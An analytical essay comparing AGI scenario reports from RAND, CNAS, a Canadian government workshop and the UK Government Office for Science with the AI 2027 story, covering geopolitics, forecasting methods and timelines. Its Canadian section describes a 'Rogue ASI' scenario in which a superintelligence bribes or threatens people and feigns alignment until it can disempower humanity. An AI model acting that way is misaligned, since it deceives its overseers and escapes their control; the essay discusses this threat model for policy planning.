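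The team made at least one major revision before settling on the eight worlds. After reviewing the literature, it drew up a smaller set of outcomes that mostly concerned governance. In one, humans kept AGI under control and enjoyed a new renaissance. In others, governments halted development, AI systems took charge, one country or alliance dominated, or nonstate groups created a "neo-medieval" world of weakened states. The team then discussed these outcomes with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers in 26 interviews of about an hour each. It used their answers and further reading to build the final eight.

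The interviewers asked which outcome was most likely, but the team published no tally of the answers, which fits its decision to choose worlds for their impact. According to the published summary, the experts thought the United States led in AI in 2025, and nearly all put China second. Virtually all worried that society would cope badly even with an aligned AGI. On governance, some wanted a single multilateral project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, while others preferred that America and a few trusted partners stay permanently ahead.

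Pavel and colleagues warn that most of their interviewees were experts in AI. The scenarios may therefore give too much weight to technical questions, and they probably omit anything the experts overlooked. The report is about world order, and a panel with more diplomats or economists might have chosen a different first axis.

### CNAS on turning AGI into power

Pavel and colleagues focus mainly on who gets AGI, while Jacob Stokes, in his report for CNAS, focuses more on what a country could do with it. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether or when it will emerge. He then applies what he calls "informed speculation", drawing on the history of rivalry between the United States and China.

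Stokes mainly argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state still has to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which requires AGI that can do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

Suppose the American navy asks Clerk, the imaginary office model of 2029, to help design a quieter submarine. A good design is ready within weeks, but the navy still needs steel, welders, sea trials and a free shipyard. If these take nine years, China has nine years to copy the design or improve its sensors. Clerk might do more for American power by catching tax fraud, provided it costs less to run than the auditors it replaces.

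RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that becomes self-reinforcing dominance rather than a temporary head start. This idea is compatible with Stokes's view, because Stokes denies only that a lead automatically becomes dominance.

He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power:

- **Economic:** faster growth and greater productive capacity.
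- **Informational:** consolidated influence over what people around the world read, see and hear.
- **Military:** new capabilities for the armed forces.
- **Safety:** large-scale misalignment or loss of control.
- **Political:** the downstream effects of AGI on politics.

These can work against one another. If American firms bought Clerk in large numbers, output might rise while millions of office workers lost their jobs and elected a government that wanted nothing to do with its allies. The country would be richer but might have less influence abroad. Stokes recommends programmes in the United States and elsewhere to cushion the effects on society, so that AGI does not damage social cohesion.

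Stokes also divides the arrival of AGI into four phases, each with different choices. First both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp, then only one has it, and finally both do. He wants officials to use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how America might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, a question that matters most if China reaches the cusp first. He advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI in case China gets it first.

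Stokes acknowledges that the phases could blur if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment or if outsiders cannot observe it. Clerk's developer keeps it in-house for a year before selling it. During that year, officials in Washington might believe that only America had AGI while officials in Beijing believed that nobody did, so the two governments would be preparing for different phases. Stokes wants the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which would reduce this confusion but not eliminate it.

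It is also uncertain how far China is pursuing AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations ("lenses") of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. He argues that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley and may never do so. If he is right, even the first phase, in which both countries pursue AGI, only partly describes China.

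Stokes wants the United States both to keep its technology and resources from aiding Chinese AI and to open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. He thinks the tension between these aims will persist and governments will have to manage it. He considers the moment favourable for talks, because the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel.

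Stokes assumes AGI for the sake of argument and sets aside the question of whether it is possible, which other writers at his think tank take seriously. A 2025 CNAS commentary in The Dispatch argued that policy should begin with humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible. Stokes's conclusions are conditional on AGI, so someone who thinks it impossible can still accept all of them.

### Canada's scenarios for 2030

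Canada is unlikely to build AGI first, but its officials have considered a more extreme future than either American report focuses on. On 26 March 2025, eight days before *AI 2027* appeared, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa. Their hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the futures they discussed. Three of its five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030.

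The scenarios combine three variables. AI capabilities can stall, plateau, keep improving fast, accelerate to AGI or grow exponentially to superintelligence. Humans either can or cannot reliably control the systems. The frontier can have many developers, two or a few leading ones, or a single leader. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose a handful.

They favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. They left out scenarios that stop at AGI because they expect many fast copies of the first AGI to make that stage brief. Although they think human control of superintelligence is highly unlikely on short timelines, they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

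In **AI Stall**, systems in 2030 are only slightly more capable than those of 2026, but they are more reliable and almost everyone uses them. The economy and crime both change quickly. Attackers use AI to break into computer networks and carry out biological attacks, while defenders are slow to adopt it. One workshop participant thought adoption alone would "entirely change the national security landscape".

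**Precarious Precipice** is set just short of AGI. AI agents can finish coding and engineering jobs that would take an expert several days, but a few missing abilities hold them back, and nobody knows whether the next breakthrough will supply them. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts too much may gradually hand its decisions to machines. Even if a government could work out the safest level of adoption, it might not be able to stay there, because a competitor could gain by going further. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that countries may have to agree on limits.

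In the **hypercompetition** scenario, companies or states own two or more controllable superintelligences. If the United States and China each have one, neither can be confident of defeating the other without suffering badly itself. This could produce a stable standoff, but miscalculation could also lead to a catastrophic war, especially early on, while each side is still racing to get ahead.

In **Hyperpower**, one company or government has the only superintelligence and uses it to hold back everyone else. The main danger is permanent tyranny by whoever controls the system. Workshop participants who discussed an American monopoly considered nuclear confrontation the first risk, since an adversary might strike before the gap grew too wide. RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing follows the same reasoning. Participants found no benefits in a Chinese monopoly, which some called "the worst thing that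 could possibly happen".

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not think an American monopoly would necessarily be safe for Americans. A leader who controlled both the army and a superintelligence could ignore courts and elections. They suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be better protected if an international body controlled the system. Its members would include rival military powers, each able to retaliate if another tried to seize the system.

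The last scenario, **Rogue ASI**, involves one or more superintelligences that humans cannot control. Such a system pays, threatens or persuades people to work for it, and pretends to be aligned until it no longer needs them. Then it disempowers or destroys humanity. Cass-Beggs and da Mota tell policymakers that in this case "the AI is the enemy". The scenario resembles the Race ending of *AI 2027*, although it comes from a workshop that a government co-hosted for its own security officials.

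They present the work as a starting point, and the final text does not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The scenarios also leave out or take as given many other variables, including energy supply, robotics, public attitudes and international relations.

Officials in other countries have done similar work. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, first developed in 2023, describes five futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". In Canada, more than thirty MPs and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national-security priority, according to *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*. The article discusses four dangers and holds that only one, loss of control, requires AI that surpasses human intelligence.

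### The case for preparing now

These analysts disagree about how capable AI will become, but most could accept the same basic argument, which starts from the concern that governments may never get a clear signal that AGI has arrived. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable, and they expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces whether companies cross it today or tomorrow. Agreements with allies, methods of inspecting data centres and emergency plans all take time to develop, so a government that waits for proof may start too late.

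Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that it would be irresponsible to have no plan even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only five per cent. For example, if superintelligence would cost an unprepared country $1 trillion, and preparation would reduce that loss by a fifth, then at a five per cent chance preparation has an expected value of $10 billion (0.05 × 0.2 × $1 trillion).

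The calculation depends on the preparations working, which is most doubtful in the most dangerous scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota believe that once a rogue superintelligence can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it, so almost all the value of preparing for that scenario lies in preventing it. They know that governments would reject some of the necessary measures today. But what is politically possible can change suddenly, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and officials can take advantage of such a change only if they already have a plan.

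The analysts also treat states as the main actors. Governments license exports, command armies and sign treaties, and they still hold most of the power at the end in all of RAND's eight worlds except the Wild Frontier and the AGI Coup. Participants in the Canadian workshop expected governments to try to take over a company's superintelligence once they understood its strategic importance. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe a version of Hypercompetition in which governments act too late and become clients of the companies. They advise states to bring AI companies under democratic control before any company builds superintelligence.

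A plan designed for one future can fail badly in another. Export controls on chips, for example, have very different results across several of RAND's scenarios. They hold China back in the Coalition of Democracies and may do so in the New '90s. In Cold War 2, each side tries to deny the other resources, but both reach AGI. In the Wild Frontier, other producers soon learn to make the chips. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the controls add to the economic pressure that convinces Beijing to take radical action while it still can. An official who was certain of the New '90s would tighten the controls as far as possible, which could lead to war if the official was wrong.

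This is the strongest reason for writing several scenarios, but the official still doesn't know what to do. Pavel and colleagues don't estimate how likely each scenario is, and without some idea of that, it is hard to judge a policy that succeeds in two scenarios, fails in two more and helps cause a war in another.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose measures to help the United States avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down. The measures include making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

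Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish two kinds of policy. "No regrets" policies, such as stronger cyber defences, would help in most scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as the ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating superintelligence, might be essential in one. Governments would normally adopt the no-regrets policies and keep the necessary bets in reserve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that it may be necessary to start on both as soon as possible. They describe the costs as relatively modest next to what is at stake.

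That is hard to accept for the whole list. A worldwide ban that governments could enforce would be expensive and hard to arrange. Some of the bets also conflict. For AI Stall, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend removing regulatory obstacles to speed up adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits on total adoption if machines begin to displace human decision makers. A government can prepare for both, but it cannot fully carry out both at once.

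Security scholars also disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between rival powers more stable. Anyone who accepts her argument has reason both to prepare early and to oppose a slowdown.

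## One detailed story or a set of alternatives

Writers of a single dated story have to decide what happens next, and may discover that two of their beliefs have a consequence they had not noticed. Scott Alexander described several such cases on Astral Codex Ten after working on *AI 2027*. He believed that the best open-source models were a year or two behind those of the leading companies. The intelligence explosion in the scenario also takes a year or two. So when the leading systems pass the human level, open-source models are only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025, and they cannot check a superintelligence. He also concluded that there would be no time for legislation or a grassroots campaign, which would leave safety to a few company insiders. A critic can challenge either conclusion by disputing the length of the explosion.

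A set of scenarios is better than a single story at showing how much outcomes can differ under the same assumption. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates the British government's 2023 set, describes two worlds in which AI progress slows. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI, job losses stay within certain sectors and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, adoption is much wider, many more people lose their jobs and security measures are less effective. A minister who expected progress to slow and had read only Slow Burn might cut a retraining budget that she would need in Open Frontier.

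Sets usually achieve this breadth by describing each scenario in less detail. RAND's short sketch of Mushroom Cloud Computing, for example, can leave out how AI development stops, while a month-by-month story with the same ending would have to explain it.

### The conjunction problem

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, even though each step is likely. With three such steps it would be 51 per cent, with five 33 per cent, and with 20 about 1 per cent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and it dates many of them to a particular month.

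Its authors accept this. One of them, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, called the scenario "roughly my 80th percentile aggressiveness prediction" when it came out, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance that AI would advance that fast or faster. They reply, as Lifland also did in his AXRP interview, that people can still learn something about similar futures by working through an unlikely story.

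For example, a ten-step story about Clerk, the imaginary office model, might have three steps that matter to a defence ministry: a laboratory builds Clerk, a foreign intelligence service copies it, and the service uses the copy to attack power grids. The other seven settle details such as which insider helps the thieves and which grid fails first. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the full story has an 11 per cent chance. But if the three important steps would be just as likely without the other details, the chance of some such attack is 51 per cent, and the ministry should prepare for it even though the full story is very likely to be wrong.

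The reply works only for details that a writer could change without changing the outcome. The date on which Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is one such detail. The theft itself may be another, since DeepCent could stay close to OpenBrain through its own research. But the story depends on the premise that automated research greatly speeds up AI progress. Someone who gives each of three such premises a 50 per cent chance, again taking them in order, arrives at 12.5 per cent for the whole family of stories. The conjunction problem is therefore a good reason to doubt the dates and plot of *AI 2027*, but it is not enough to determine whether the danger is real.

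Sets of scenarios have the same problem, since each scenario in a set is also a conjunction. For its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, to get 32 combinations. It eliminated the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five. The 2026 version uses six uncertainties on five-point scales, which allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and still has five scenarios. The five scenarios can illustrate very different futures, but expecting one of them to come true would be the same mistake as expecting *AI 2027* to come true in full.

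### How AI 2027 compares with events so far

Because *AI 2027* gives numbers and dates, the AI Futures Project could check its own predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) assessed 15 quantitative predictions and found that, overall, progress was moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, though it acknowledged that some had been easy to get right.

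In August the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. Kokotajlo's own figure was about 75 per cent. The table gives some results from both rounds.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
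| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's distance behind the best American models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

The overall percentages depend heavily on how the forecasters combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so in February the forecasters averaged within each category first to stop that subject from dominating. This gave 65 per cent, a less favourable result for them than the simple average of the individual predictions (75 per cent) or the median (84 per cent). For the August round they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly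 been on schedule. The rise from 65 to about 75 per cent is therefore weak evidence that AI progress sped up between the two rounds.

It can even be unclear what the original prediction was. Time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they published, which contained an error.

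The authors graded their own forecast. Outsiders can check the benchmark scores and much of the financial data, but nobody can directly observe "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that the authors had given themselves only 17 per cent for it. Kokotajlo answered that they now think uplift was lower in April 2025, when the story begins, than they had first estimated, but that it has since risen about as steeply as they expected. Lifland, however, said the 17 per cent meant that progress was 17 per cent slower than predicted, which would be a much better result. It is hard to count the figure for or against the authors until they agree on what it means.

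Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. Survey respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. Their forecast of the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. The AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses the survey, so that analysis is not an independent check either.

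*AI 2027* did worst on politics and public opinion. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though it now suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. It also concedes that the Chinese leadership has probably not given AI the priority it has in the story. National-security analysts know these subjects well, and the misses matter because the race in *AI 2027* depends on how Beijing behaves.

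The grades are much weaker evidence about 2027 itself. One reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which progress continues much as before and one in which it suddenly becomes explosive. Accurate predictions about the first do not show that the second will happen. The newsletter's author similarly noted that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier predict much the same events until strong AGI arrives. Lifland disagreed and expects useful evidence before then, though he worries that people will fail to act on it.

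Kokotajlo uses the grades to rescale the scenario's whole timeline. *AI 2027* covers about 33 months from its publication to the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would take about 51 months and finish in mid-2029. This is reasonable if the world is following the same path more slowly, but no change of speed will make the scenario fit if AI research turns out to depend on something that automated coders cannot supply. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade the claims about alignment the way they grade a benchmark score, at least until something goes badly wrong.

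### Whether a set of scenarios can be wrong

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It says the real future will contain elements of every scenario and could move from one to another. Its scenarios for 2030 range from AI that outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all of them. It is hard to imagine an outcome in 2030 that would prove this set of scenarios wrong.

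A critic can still test a set of scenarios for omissions. For example, the only scenario in which AI progress takes off also has weak international cooperation and severe risks from misaligned systems. If progress took off while governments cooperated closely, the set would have left out an important combination. Some claims that accompany the scenarios are also predictions that anyone can check later, such as the expectation that a few companies will continue to dominate frontier AI until 2030.

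Users of the set can also score it by supplying the missing probabilities themselves. The five scenarios overlap too much to be given separate probabilities, but they fall into three groups according to whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Suppose one department gives these a 20, 60 and 20 per cent chance, a second department gives them 60, 30 and 10, and progress continues. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, adds up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting the true outcome as 1 and the others as 0, so lower scores are better. The first department scores 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.24, and the second scores 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86. One result would not show that the first department forecasts better in general, but both departments would have made forecasts that could be checked.

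This measures the users' judgement but doesn't show whether the set of scenarios was any good. Testing the scenarios themselves would require comparing officials who planned with them to similar officials who planned without them, and seeing whose policies worked better as events unfolded. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government use its scenarios and regularly ask for them, but this is not evidence that the scenarios lead to better decisions.

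Signposts allow parts of a scenario to be tested earlier. Sarma and colleagues say that planners should revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Events can contradict a signpost like this. If AI passed the threshold but progress stayed slow for years afterwards, the signpost would have been a poor predictor of faster progress.

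Both thresholds need more work before an official could rely on them. The first has no required success rate. In February 2026, the best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, according to figures the Government Office for Science cites. It is unclear whether a model that finished three-week projects half the time would meet the threshold. The companies hold most of the evidence on whether the second has been met. Sarma and colleagues want them to measure automation in a standard way but expect competition and fear of regulation to make them reluctant to share the results.

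### Testing policies against scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios. They observe that an official who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change it. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different investment plan or diplomatic strategy. An official reading *AI 2027* could similarly ask which decisions would alter its course.

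The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a harsher test. Anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. The proposal quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI. If America wins by a year and China starts a crash programme to catch up, the strategy is incomplete unless it specifies whether America would sabotage that programme, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy a year of faster growth.

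Writing a detailed scenario helped the AI Futures Project catch a mistake of its own. While drafting *AI 2040*, the forecasters wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either built a superhuman coder. They then realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist, so they added an emergency programme to develop it earlier in the story. The finished scenario, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

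Some policies fail in one scenario and work in another. The AI Futures Project gives the example of making AI companies legally liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to DeepCent, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. But if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts and companies will still exist afterwards, and liability could make companies more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says the debate should then be about which scenario is more plausible. An official who cannot settle that debate has good reason to test the policy against several scenarios.

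Critics of the proposal doubt that leaders follow incentives so closely. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog said that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy even if it changed nobody's interests. Kokotajlo replied that a plan that needs a major actor to behave irrationally is not hopeless, but its author should explain why the actor would behave that way. Another commenter wanted each scenario to state who has the authority to order a pause and who could override it. National-security analysts could help with that, since they know how governments make such decisions.

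A report can combine the two forms. The Centre for Future Generations gives each of its five scenarios a year-by-year storyline and several possible endings. This makes hidden assumptions easier to find without committing the reader to one future, but it gives a busy official much more to read.

### Vividness and anchoring

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, a tendency psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project warns that this can affect scenario writers too. They may become more confident because they have filled in the details, even if they remain confused about the parts they skipped. The Project calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method.

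These warnings come from general psychology, and evidence about the readers of *AI 2027* is mostly anecdotal. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that his median for AGI had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that he was "far from the only person" to see 2027 as a confident prediction. He was a sceptic arguing in a comment thread, so his impression is weak evidence of how a typical official would read the scenario. But it does show that people may not remember the probability distributions published alongside a story.

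The authors seem less attached to their story than this might suggest. Their timelines grew longer during 2025 and slightly shorter by August 2026. After working on the scenario, Alexander still doubted that superintelligence could transform industry within a year. But when three of their methods for predicting automated coding gave similar dates in August, the forecasters conceded they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

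A set of scenarios can also anchor people. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. A set that runs from slow progress to takeoff makes it easy to settle on the middle. The Government Office for Science wants every British government department to use its five scenarios as a shared baseline. This should make their plans more consistent, but if the set omits something important, every department could miss it.

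A government could measure these effects fairly cheaply. It could ask officials for their probabilities, give some of them *AI 2027* and others a set of scenarios such as RAND's, and ask again a month later. If the first group's estimates moved sharply towards 2027 and the second group's did not, the government would have good reason to worry about vivid stories. If the second group's estimates moved towards whichever scenario was most dramatic, writing more scenarios would not be enough.

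## When AGI arrives

*AI 2027* gives a month for each new system, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. The RAND and CNAS scenario reports don't predict when AGI will arrive, but advise planners to be ready for it.

### What each text says about dates

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the timelines supplement to the story, defines a company as having a superhuman coder if it could use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each working at 30 times human speed. A company with 1,000 engineers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents, which could do as much coding as 900,000 people. The agents have to carry out experiments but don't have to decide which ones are worth running, so a superhuman coder could still fall well short of AGI.

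The forecasters themselves expected this milestone later than it happens in the story. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gives their medians as 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Eli Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, the forecasting firm Schwarz belongs to. The ranges were wide, with Lifland's running from 2026 to beyond 2050. But 2027 was among the most likely years in all their model-based forecasts.

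The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group's *About Us* page explains that the exercise starts there because it is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Lifland's median for the coder was 2030, so this confidence can hardly extend to the month. The claim makes more sense as a prediction that when the first such coder appears, security will be too weak to stop China from stealing it and no government will yet have intervened in a major way.

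According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2029 during 2025 and Lifland's to roughly 2032. Kokotajlo cited better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with its new medians. Lifland's median had moved by about two years, but counting from the story's 2027 would give five. Sarma and colleagues seem to make the same comparison in a footnote to their review for RAND, which lists Kokotajlo as moving from about 2027 to about 2030, although his median for AGI was 2028 when the story came out.

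The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines in April 2026, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened them slightly again. These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause by companies or governments would delay AGI without proving the forecasters wrong. FutureSearch's forecasters had been the most cautious and had found the story far-fetched, but a year after its publication one of them wrote that many of its predictions looked "scarily close" to reality and that he was revising his own.

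On the national-security side, Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to giving a date. They set their Canadian scenarios in 2030 but say in a footnote that the year could just as well be 2027 or 2035, which would change only how likely each level of capability is.

| Text or forecaster | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the story | Superhuman coder, then AGI, then superintelligence | March, July and December 2027 |
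| Jurkovic, Lifland and FutureSearch, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, after their 2025 revisions | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2029 and roughly 2032 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Full automation of coding | Slightly earlier than in the previous update |
| Pavel and colleagues, for RAND | AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can | None |
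| Stokes, for CNAS | AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks | None; he assumes it exists or is imminent |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities | 2030 as a planning horizon |

### What a missing date hides

Leaving out the date has advantages. Stokes's argument about turning AGI into power applies whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048, and newspapers can't accuse him of pushing back a predicted date. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule the whole industry tried to keep. If a government announced that it expected AGI in 2029, its rivals might speed up their own development.

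Preparations take time, so a plan without a date still contains an assumption about how much warning there will be. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, which leaves almost no warning. In RAND's exercise about a Chinese AGI programme, China has 12 months to reach its goal. Pavel and colleagues do not specify an interval, so an official can assume whatever figure is convenient.

A ministry that starts three projects in October 2026 might need 18 months to recruit and vet a team that can test frontier models, four years to build a data centre that foreign spies cannot penetrate, and six years to negotiate an inspection agreement with China. If AGI arrived in December 2027, none of these would be ready. By December 2030 the team and the data centre would be ready, and by December 2033 the agreement would be too. A cheap, quick substitute for the data centre would therefore make sense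 if the ministry thought 2027 likely, but would waste money if it expected 2033.

Sarma and colleagues say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "of limited operational consequence". They are right that preparation should start now in both cases, but they are less convincing about what to do first, because they concede elsewhere that many of the preparations they recommend might not be finished in time on the shortest credible timelines. They also concede that better unemployment insurance and retraining would take years of legislative and administrative work.

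A plan could rely on signposts instead of a date if officials acted on them, but the record so far is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They therefore advise against treating such events as automatic triggers. Without a date or automatic triggers, a plan depends on officials recognising the approach of AGI at the time, when experts will probably still be arguing about it.

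Cass-Beggs and da Mota show that even a rough estimate of when AGI will arrive can change the advice. They warn that AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away, so governments should raise awareness, improve their understanding and develop policy all at once. A government with 20 years could do these things one at a time and make fewer mistakes.

### RAND's review of the forecasters

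Sarma and colleagues divide experts into three archetypes. One group, the scaling maximalists, think that current methods, with more computing power and help from AI with the research, will produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Their example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

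Paradigm shift advocates agree that AGI will build on deep learning, the method behind today's models, but think it needs something more. Some think targeted improvements will be enough and expect AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s, while others think it will take a more radical change and expect it in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

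Economic sceptics may accept any date for AGI itself. They expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later, because they think companies and governments will be slow to adopt AGI.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge in their review that the archetypes overlap. *AI 2027* fits the first, scaling maximalism, rather badly, although they call the scenario the most detailed public statement of that view. They say scaling maximalists regard better algorithms as incidental compared with more computing power. In *AI 2027*, however, automated researchers make the decisive advances by improving algorithms, and the "progress multiplier" measures how much they speed up that progress.

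Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when companies spend $10 billion or more on training a single model, which could help settle which camp is right about capability. Both camps expect such a model to score higher on existing benchmarks, but they disagree about whether it will handle problems unlike anything in its training data. Nobody yet has a reliable test that separates real generalisation from very good pattern matching.

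The review is sceptical of every method of predicting when AGI will arrive. In surveys, experts have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked, though the data on this are limited. One analysis of 95 predictions could not distinguish experts' predictions from laypeople's or from earlier failed predictions. Prediction markets work well on short-term questions, but a bet on AGI can tie up money for decades, and a rich participant with shares in AI companies could move a small market.

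Other forecasters estimate when computers will match the processing power of the human brain. Estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and small changes to the assumptions can move the result by decades. The best-known model of this kind, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, gave a median date of around 2050. Analyses that update such models with newer data give dates around 2030.

Extending a trend in test scores avoids guesses about the brain, but the tests have problems of their own. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the best score rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. After that, the leading models' scores differed too little to be much use for comparing them. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options on this test 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training.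 OpenAI funded another benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its model's results.

Sarma and colleagues nonetheless consider it significant that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. They rate this shift, along with the growth in computing power and investment, as a highly robust signal, and any specific year as a weak one. The shift would be stronger evidence if the methods were as independent as Sarma and colleagues suggest. Forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new models, and the review itself warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks, which can lead to shared mistakes. It also cites an "independent European policy assessment" that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but RAND published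 that assessment too.

### Two outside checks

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI and published new results in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts' medians imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though medians do not combine exactly this way.

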